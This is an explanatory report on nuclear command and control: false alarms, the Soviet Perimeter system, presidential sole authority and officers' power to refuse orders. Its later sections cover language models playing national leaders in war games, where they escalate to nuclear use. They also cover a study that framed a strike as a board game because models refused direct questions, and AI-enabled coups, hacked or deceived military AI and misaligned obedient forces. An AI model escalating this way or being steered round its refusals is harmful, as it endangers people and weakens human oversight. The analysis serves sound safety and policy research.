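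These studies suggest that training could help, but a short introductory course might leave people as overconfident as the group in Horowitz and Kahn's results. Petrov, at the other extreme, knew his system well. Few duty officers will have written the software they monitor, and even the people who built a modern neural network may be unable to explain a particular output.

The errors of 1980 were also easy to spot. The three clues the officers relied on could all disappear if an AI system combined all the data into one assessment. Every command post might see the same picture, and it might show a plausible attack because the system had learned what an attack should look like. If the sensor readings reached officers only as part of the assessment, nobody would notice that the sensors had detected nothing. Podvig imagines the 1980 display as an AI-generated assessment and doubts that a call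 to NORAD would settle the matter if NORAD didn't know how the system had produced the assessment.

There is also a good case for using AI in warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, was developing software in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of earlier ones, or recognise from odd readings that a sensor was failing. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that good automation could give leaders more time in a crisis. Fewer false alarms would also ease Brown's worry that officers might come to ignore a real alarm.

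The benefit is most convincing for routine work, because thousands of conferences in 18 months produced many examples of harmless heat sources and test launches from which a system could learn. No one has examples of a real mass attack, and the alarms that escalated furthest had unusual causes, such as a test scenario on live screens or sunlight at a rare angle. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automated systems are often brittle in new situations, and that an opponent can feed a neural network data designed to fool it. Agahi adds that deciding whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that the software may lack, and points to the flawed targeting intelligence reported in the 2026 war with Iran.

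A system that removed most false alarms would also give officers much less practice in doubting alarms. In 1980 they dismissed harmless signals every day. With such a system, they might see one alarm in several years, from software that had almost never been wrong in front of them, but in the invented example above that alarm would still probably be false. Regular drills with false alarms could replace some of the lost practice. So could the rule SAC adopted after June 1980, if officers kept direct access to sensor data that had not passed through the AI and had to check it before raising the alert.

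## The Soviet Perimeter system and automated retaliation

A false alarm is most dangerous when leaders believe they will lose the chance to retaliate if they wait. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began designing Perimeter, a system for launching surviving missiles in retaliation even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand". No other publicly known system has automated nuclear retaliation to the same extent.

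### From the General Staff to the missiles

Soviet launch orders normally came from a living leader. According to Russian Defense Policy, a blog about the Russian military, the Soviet leader or one of the few others with authority would enter codes and press a button, with only seconds to think. Missile crews would then see the order on a panel and turn their keys. A surprise attack on Moscow could kill everyone authorized to give the order or cut the communication lines to the crews.

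A leader who survived might also hesitate. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders heard a briefing on an imagined war with the United States. The briefing projected that 80 million Soviets would die and 85 percent of industry would be lost. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

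Eisenhower had responded to the danger of decapitation by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union relied mostly on equipment, with a small crew in a bunker. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, revealed the system to the American public after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials corroborated key details. He describes four steps:

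1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends a message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Equipment in the bunker monitors for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If it detects both, it assembles a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
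4. Command rockets, which carry transmitters instead of warheads, fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes. Their signals launch the nuclear missiles without any action by local crews.

The Soviet military rehearsed this sequence on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

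The activation message is also a safeguard. The bunker crew has custody of the equipment but cannot produce a valid launch order until the General Staff sends its part of the code.

Journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, gives three conditions for a launch: higher authority must have given permission in advance, seismic sensors must detect nuclear strikes on the ground, and all communications must be lost. A repeat of the 1983 false alarm would not have met these conditions, because sunlight reflecting off clouds caused that alarm and would not register on seismic sensors.

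The conditions protect less well against a real explosion with an unexpected cause. An accident with a Soviet warhead near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the communication lines. Accurate sensor readings would then lead to the false conclusion that the country was under attack. The published descriptions also don't mention any way for the equipment to identify an attacker.

RAND, the American research institute, treats a false warning of attack from the system as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when leaders would also be most likely to activate the system.

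### How much the crew decided

According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version with nobody in the bunker, but the leadership rejected it. An important witness was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications. Blair also describes a small team in the bunker, but his account and Hoffman's are not fully independent. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Yarynich shared key details with Blair in the early 1990s, so part of the evidence for the human role comes from one man.

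Blair and Hoffman also differ on the crew's role. Blair writes that the team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In Hoffman's version, duty officers launch the command rockets once the three conditions hold. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) go further in *Out of the Loop*, saying that the system transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker. An officer with that authority could refuse to launch because something seemed wrong, while a technician following a checklist might also stop the launch but would not have been told that the decision was his.

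The crew would have been underground, with no communications and sensors reporting nuclear explosions, so they could hardly have checked the report against anything else. Petrov could at least telephone his superiors. Having a human in the loop may therefore have added less protection than one might expect, although an officer might still have refused to launch because he did not want to kill millions of people after his own country was gone.

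Accounts of whether the system was on are easier to reconcile. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that it went on active duty in 1985 with three officers waiting underground. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on combat alert at all times. Former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues said that leaders were supposed to activate it only in a crisis. These accounts can all be true if crews staffed the bunker every day while the General Staff held back the activation message.

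Other former officials told interviewers that the Soviet Union had studied a dead hand, and perhaps developed one, but had never deployed it. They may have meant the fully automatic version, since people use "dead hand" for both versions. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said more recently that Perimeter still functions and that Russia has improved it. Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what he meant by either claim.

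### A reason to wait

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a 2009 Wired article in which Yarynich and another source, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter's purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. Yarynich did not regard the system as a doomsday machine, and Zheleznyakov said it was there "to cool down all these hotheads".

Suppose a leader hears of an attack that may be a false alarm. If he waits and the attack is real, he may lose the chance to retaliate. With Perimeter, he can activate the system and wait, because the surviving missiles will still fire if warheads land, and nothing will happen if none do. He no longer has to launch on warning to guarantee retaliation.

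The argument that Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait before retaliating is a good one, but it covers only one reason for haste. A leader might also want to fire early to destroy enemy missiles before they took off, and Perimeter does not remove that incentive. He would also have to trust the system to work after an attack that nobody could fully rehearse. No Soviet leader is known to have chosen to wait because he had Perimeter, so the claim rests on what insiders said years later about its purpose.

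Yarynich called it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, because it could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it. A secret system can still calm the leaders who own it. But an American planner in the 1980s could have wrongly believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, because Moscow had chosen not to reveal the system.

Russian officials have since spoken more openly about the system. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump responded the next day by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

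### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin, called for a similar system in the United States. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and AI were shrinking the time a president would have to detect an attack, decide what to do and send an order. They called this "attack-time compression" and wrote that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

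A "dead hand" can wait for nuclear explosions or act on warning of an attack. Perimeter waited for explosions, so it didn't need to be fast. An American version that also waited would do much the same job as the missile submarines that would already survive a first strike. One that acted on warning would need to be fast, but its software would have to judge reports like those of June 1980, when a faulty chip caused displays to show thousands of missiles that didn't exist. Only the second kind of system addresses attack-time compression, and it is far more dangerous than Perimeter.

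*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied a month later that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Even people who want more AI in nuclear operations have generally not called for it to make launch decisions. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, also wrote, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making."

Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike, as an example of how such software could mislead. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Training data could bias an automated launch system in the same way. An enemy might also hack it. In war games that Jacquelyn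 Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system in one scenario launched a nuclear attack.

Russia probably has more reason than the United States to automate retaliation. It depends more on land-based missiles, while the United States has submarines at sea that an attacker would struggle to find. A government that doubts its weapons or command posts would survive an attack has more use for automated retaliation. There may also be a political reason. Blair described the American arrangement as having "less technical gadgetry" but spreading launch authority among more people. Leaders who don't trust their generals with that authority may prefer a machine they can switch off. These incentives don't show that Russia has put modern AI into Perimeter.

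### Are automated threats more believable?

Automation could also help a country that wants to threaten others. A leader who threatens a nuclear attack on another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite his own country's destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out the window, he can no longer swerve, and the other driver, if he sees this, has to give way.

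Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated launch system has the same effect. Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some participants read that he had kept the launch decision for himself, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of Parliament read both accounts of how the launch would be decided.

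The table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin controlled.

| British sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Slightly lower | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

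In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. When they left that statement out of the second study, automation no longer had a clear effect on whether people would defy the threat.

The results from Parliament are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. Members were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, but they didn't think nuclear use was any more likely. If automation had made the threat more credible, their estimates should have risen. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The difference was only 0.18 on the full seven-point scale, so the result is weak support for the theory.

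The experiment also removed the main practical obstacle, which is proving to an enemy that the system is on. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this. A real government would have to prove it despite the fact that software can contain an off switch no outsider knows about. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems, but they worry that some government might see an advantage in one, including for an invasion like the one in their scenario.

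### Language models as national leaders

Perimeter's sensors checked fixed conditions and did not judge what an enemy intended. Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make such judgements by asking them to play national leaders in a crisis.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early crisis simulation with language models making the decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how five models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict, over 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and with no predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China, and found that the models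 could be more aggressive than the experts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received them as descriptions without numbers. Payne also gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible was told that it was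 an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The figures below are shares of the games each model played, and a model's game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
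| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made its move more severe. In one game, it had ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into a full exchange.

No model ever used any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

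GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem unusually restrained. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other differences between the scenarios.

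The rules of the game explain some of the violence. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough territorial lead won the game, regardless of deaths. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that its opportunity might not come again. But the rules didn't require either side to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

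### Why newer tests disagree

Two studies from August 2026 used simpler tests and produced very different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five responses to each of 76 crises that international relations experts had written. They repeated every question five times with the options in random order. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

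*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game. Their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Four models launched in nearly every run, even when their side was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when it was level or ahead, but did so in 90 percent of runs when it would otherwise lose.

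GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests while holding the model constant.

| Test | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country until a fixed last turn | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Make one final move against an enemy that can't retaliate | Every run |
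| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

Some of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in another. If a model chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time and each choice were independent, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Payne's deadline games averaged 11 turns, for which the same calculation gives 20 percent, far below the 100 percent he observed. Differences in the task must account for most of the gap. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and Payne's games rewarded the more forceful side with territory, while Jensen and colleagues asked only for a recommended course of action.

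Small changes in wording also affected the results. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it was already winning, launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, an instruction to write out all of its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 percent. Five other models showed no such language effect. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear strategy, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison.

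These percentages therefore can't predict how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the exercise as a game. A defence ministry would also give a model its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its answers. Newer models have also replaced those in the studies. The tests can show that a model's restraint in one setting doesn't carry over to another. Before relying on a model, a ministry would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with and without deadlines, and in every language its staff might use.

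It would also have to ask each question more than once. In 24 percent of the escalation questions that Jensen and colleagues repeated, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An official who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that the model might answer differently if asked again.

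## Presidential sole authority and the people who could refuse

In the United States, any AI system that recommended a nuclear strike would be advising the president, who has sole authority to order one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), neither his military leaders nor Congress can overrule him. Staff in the war room check his identity code but have no procedure for examining his reasons or his state of mind. The president is exempt from the two-person rule that applies to everyone below him who handles a nuclear weapon.

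Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with this arrangement.

### Why there is no second vote

In August 1945, Truman reserved the decision to use atomic bombs for himself to stop further bombing, so sole authority began as a restraint on generals. Knight-Boyle shows that the justification later reversed, and officials now defend sole authority mainly because it lets the United States use nuclear weapons quickly.

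The president did once need another government's consent to use atomic weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use them against anyone else unless both agreed, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 effectively ended the agreement. In 1950, after American bombers and bomb parts began arriving at British bases, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, went to Washington to seek a written promise of consultation. Truman would put in writing only that he hoped nobody would need the bomb and that he wanted to keep Attlee informed.

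Later promises to allies were all qualified. A 1952 understanding made the use of British bases in an emergency a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they would consult them "if time permits". Either phrase would let a president skip the consultation in the kind of emergency the allies feared most. A 1951 State Department paper had set out the American position that commitments to others should "in no way" limit the president's authority.

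In December 1962, President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that "history had given him this power".

The practical argument for sole authority is that an enemy could kill or cut off anyone else who had to agree, or that person could take too long to decide. This is a serious objection to requiring a second vote when missiles are on their way, but a much weaker one when the president wants to strike first, because he then chooses when to act.

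As the Cold War went on, even the advance permissions disappeared. Knight-Boyle reports that the last formal one, which let NORAD's commander use small nuclear weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, appears to have ended in 1992. Submarine crews were technically able to launch without an outside code until 1997. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told her that officials came to think the risks of predelegation outweighed the benefits. These changes made a launch by a rogue officer less likely, but they also made the decision to launch depend more on the president's judgement.

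China has a similar arrangement. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes a rule that gives sole launch authority to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and held that a launch officer did not need to know this, but Hering disagreed. A board of inquiry found that he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he was out of the service by 1975.

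He had asked about the one part of the launch process that the codes could not cover. A code proves that a message is genuine, but it can't show the state of mind of the person who gave the order. He had not refused an order himself. The Air Force had a reason to worry about his question, because an enemy who expects launch crews to hesitate may doubt that they would retaliate. But an organisation that removes people for asking such questions will end up with crews who are less likely to refuse.

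The following summer, the Pentagon's leadership came to share this worry. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon neared resignation over Watergate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that commanders should check unusual White House orders with Schlesinger or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on them.

The story rests on what Schlesinger and other officials told reporters. No written instruction has come to light, and it isn't clear how many commanders heard of it. If he did give the instruction, he added a requirement for a second person's approval by word of mouth, without any legal power to do so. This might have stopped a reckless order from Nixon, but it might also have delayed the response to a real Soviet attack that week while commanders tried to reach one of two men by telephone.

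General Milley's case is better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd supporting President Trump stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called him to ask what would stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then gathered officers responsible for the war room to review the launch procedure. According to *Peril*, a 2021 book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he told them that he had to be part of the procedure and had each officer confirm that they understood.

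Milley told senators that September that he had been refreshing his staff on the process and had never tried to put himself in the chain of command. In a memorandum to Congress, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he wrote that the chairman would join the decision conference to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". That is an advisory role, which the chairman is entitled to play. But an officer who has just promised not to proceed without the chairman might treat his absence or silence as a reason to stop. Milley may therefore have gained some power to delay a launch without changing any rule.

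### What officers say they would do

In November 2017, Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the armed forces do not follow orders blindly and must refuse illegal ones. He said that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know.

Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, pointed out at the same hearing that a president could replace a commander who resisted. A few days later, at a conference in Canada, General John Hyten, who then ran STRATCOM, described a less confrontational outcome. He said he would tell the president if an order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out another option. The Congressional Research Service also thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation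 and a changed order than to a refusal.

An officer would judge the order by the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Military lawyers apply these tests years beforehand, when planners prepare the strike options in the president's book, so an officer who receives one of those options has a reason to think it lawful. American military law also lets a subordinate presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, and he disobeys at his own risk.

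The lawyers can't review the circumstances in which a strike is ordered, though. A strike that would be lawful in reply to an attack might be unlawful if unprovoked. The STRATCOM commander would know which situation applied. A missile crew would have only a short coded message and perhaps no news from outside, so the people who turn the keys are the least able to judge whether they should. Only a few senior officers are realistically in a position to refuse, and the president can dismiss them.

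### The submarine B-59

The most famous nuclear refusal, aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, may not have been a refusal. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges around the submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to signal that it should surface. The crew didn't know about the signal. They had been under water for hours in extreme heat and bad air, with no contact with Moscow.

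Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking with the political officer and with Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, and decided to surface. The popular version adds a vote among three officers on whether to fire, in which only Arkhipov was against.

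Other Soviet submarine commanders doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. Arkhipov, who died in 1998, wrote in his account that the greatest danger came after the submarine surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it, fired near it and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights, and a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight. Historians also disagree about what Savitsky's instructions allowed and whether a formal rule required Arkhipov's consent.

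The evidence supports the account that Savitsky, a captain under great strain, had a nuclear weapon and a calm colleague, Arkhipov, beside him. The episode was dangerous, but the evidence doesn't firmly establish that Arkhipov vetoed a launch. He was on board because of his flotilla duties, and a submarine without a staff officer of his standing would have lacked any influence he had. If he did restrain Savitsky, he was checking a fellow officer's impulse, since no leader in Moscow had ordered an attack.

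### Bills to require consent

Earlier reforms, such as coded locks, guarded against rogue officers and accidents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* says that reformers now want to prevent an unwise first strike by the president.

The best-known bill is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey first introduced in 2016. It would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, but the president could still retaliate on his own authority. The Congressional Research Service also lists a bill to renounce first use altogether and a weaker one that would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out certain orders. None of these bills has become law. *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition on the letter-writing service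 Resistbot, complains that the current Lieu and Markey bill has no Republican cosponsors.

The war with Iran made the issue more urgent in 2026. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that President Trump showed many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons. By November, more than 200 organisations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

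Supporters of requiring a congressional vote before a nuclear first strike argue that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, that a first strike would start one, and that a president who has not been attacked has time to ask. Opponents reply that the United States has deliberately never ruled out first use, because the possibility may deter a large conventional or biological attack on its allies. They argue that needing a vote would make it harder for a president to make that threat, and that a debate would warn the enemy. Lawyers could also disagree about what counts as a first strike. If satellites showed an enemy fuelling missiles for an imminent launch, for example, they could dispute whether attacking those missiles would qualify.

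It is unsettled whether Congress may impose such a limit on the commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists called this an "unresolved question" in *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* on the day of Kehler's testimony, and no court has had to answer it since.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2018 that the secretary of defense should certify that a first-strike order is valid and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. This would be faster than seeking approval from Congress and easier to keep secret. But the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so they might not act independently when it was most needed. Peter Feaver, who also testified in 2017, has warned that changes to nuclear command tend to have unintended side effects, and that a reform can do more harm than the problem it was meant to fix.

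A law requiring congressional consent would limit the president's authority to order a strike but not his ability to order one, because his code would still work. It would mainly affect the officers who receive the order. At present, they would have to judge within minutes whether the strike was necessary and proportionate, against their own commander in chief. Under the Lieu and Markey bill, they could ask whether an attack had occurred and whether Congress had voted. Those questions are far easier to answer, and an officer who refused could cite the statute.

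### Torges's argument about obedient machines

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) is the strongest application of this history to AI. It was written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very capable AI. Torges starts with how a military turns a general order into action. When a commander orders the capture of an island, officers below break that order into smaller ones until someone steers a particular ship to a particular place. The force acts together because almost everybody obeys.

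But soldiers may question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". Torges regards this narrow freedom as a safeguard that can keep the damage from spreading to everyone below if someone high in the hierarchy turns traitor or makes a terrible mistake.

Automation removes the possibility of refusal if the machines that replace people simply obey. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated. Militaries are also developing lead drones that take a broad task, such as suppressing air defences in one area, and divide it among a swarm, which moves the human up a level in the chain of command. Torges describes the end point of this process, where one person commands a wholly automated force.

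Whoever controlled that top position would control everything below it. Torges warns that an enemy could hack the system, an insider could use it to stage a coup, or the AI could be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and commanders did not intend. The danger grows well before full automation, because it is easier to corrupt a few people or machines than a thousand. Torges also expects militaries to drift towards this arrangement, since machines don't tire and a country whose rival automates may feel forced to follow.

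The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse. Suppose a general needs the cooperation of several commanders, each of whom would independently agree with a probability of 90 percent. The chance of getting everyone needed is 90 percent with one commander, 35 percent with ten, and about half of one percent with fifty. If fifty copies of one AI model replaced the commanders, and all judged the order alike, the chance would go back to 90 percent. Real officers influence one another, and a coup that seems to be winning attracts people who would otherwise have stayed out, so needing many people offers less protection than these figures imply.

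Refusal outside the army also matters. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson explains that plotters who take the capital still need other parts of the state and the economy to cooperate. He gives the example of Ghana, where a military coup was followed by widespread dissatisfaction. A government that could run offices, police and industry with AI would need less of this cooperation.

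### The three safeguards

Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from nuclear practice. One, *integrity of command*, means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Nuclear forces use authentication codes and hardened communications for this. An AI force would need cryptographic signatures on its orders. It would make sense for an office separate from the operating command to hold the signing keys, as banks separate the people who approve payments from those who send them. The protection would also have to cover software updates and retraining, because a person who can change what the machines will do doesn't need to forge an order.

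*Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or system can use. A nuclear submarine crew that launched without orders could fire only its own missiles. For AI, containment would mean separate commands with no shared master account, and models from more than one developer, so that one hidden flaw could not affect them all. A defence ministry would also have to install updates in stages. These measures would give up some of the speed and coordination that made automation attractive.

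*Soundness of command* is a check on whether the order itself is acceptable. It can require more than one party to authorize the use of force, or allow subordinates to refuse an order on narrow grounds such as legality.

Commanders have good reason to want the other two safeguards, which keep enemies and malfunctioning machines from taking control away from them. But a check on soundness takes some control away from the commander, who usually has to agree to it. The American record supports Torges's argument. Presidents paid for locks on weapons that other people held, but from Truman onwards they refused to promise an ally anything that might bind their own decision.

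That record also shows a weakness in the precedent. American nuclear command has strong integrity and considerable containment, but almost no soundness check at the top. The record contains no working model of a second vote, only informal improvisations by Schlesinger and Milley and bills that did not pass.

### How often has refusal mattered?

No American president since 1945 is known to have ordered a nuclear attack, so no American officer has had the chance to refuse one. Hering asked a question, while Schlesinger and Milley prepared for orders that never came. Petrov judged a computer's warning to be false and told his superiors so, but he didn't disobey anyone. John Bordne, a former airman, described something closer to a refusal. He said that in October 1962 missile crews on Okinawa received launch orders by mistake and that a captain, William Bassett, stopped them because the details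 looked wrong. Other veterans of the missile units there dispute the story, and no document confirms it.

The launch system's designers also tried to make refusal at the lower levels ineffective. Any two of the five crews in a missile squadron can launch its missiles, so a launch would still succeed about 81 percent of the time even if each crew independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing. Missile crews were already, by design, close to the obedient machines that Torges fears.

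Refusal may still have value, because a president who expects his commanders to object may never give the order, though there would be no record of that success. The evidence for Torges's safety valve has to come mostly from coups and ordinary wars, where orders pass through thousands of people and some soldiers have refused.

He gives less attention to the risk that officers who can reject a bad order can also reject a good one, or act on their own. Truman feared that kind of independence in 1948, and an obedient machine would have removed the danger. Whether automation makes a force safer therefore depends partly on whether the greater danger to a country comes from its officers or from the person who commands them.

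### Could an AI refuse, and on whose judgement?

Developers already train AI models to decline some requests, but training one to refuse the right orders is harder. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines a General Rennick who commands a corps of robotic vehicles and drones through an AI. Rennick says that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders the corps to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon and to jam Congress's communications.

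A human colonel could phone a friend in Washington or turn on the news, but the AI might know only what Rennick's headquarters let it see. It would need sources of information that the commander doesn't control, and even then a skilled liar might deceive it. An enemy could also exploit its willingness to refuse by feeding it evidence that a lawful order was illegal. Because every copy might react the same way, one successful deception could immobilise the whole force.

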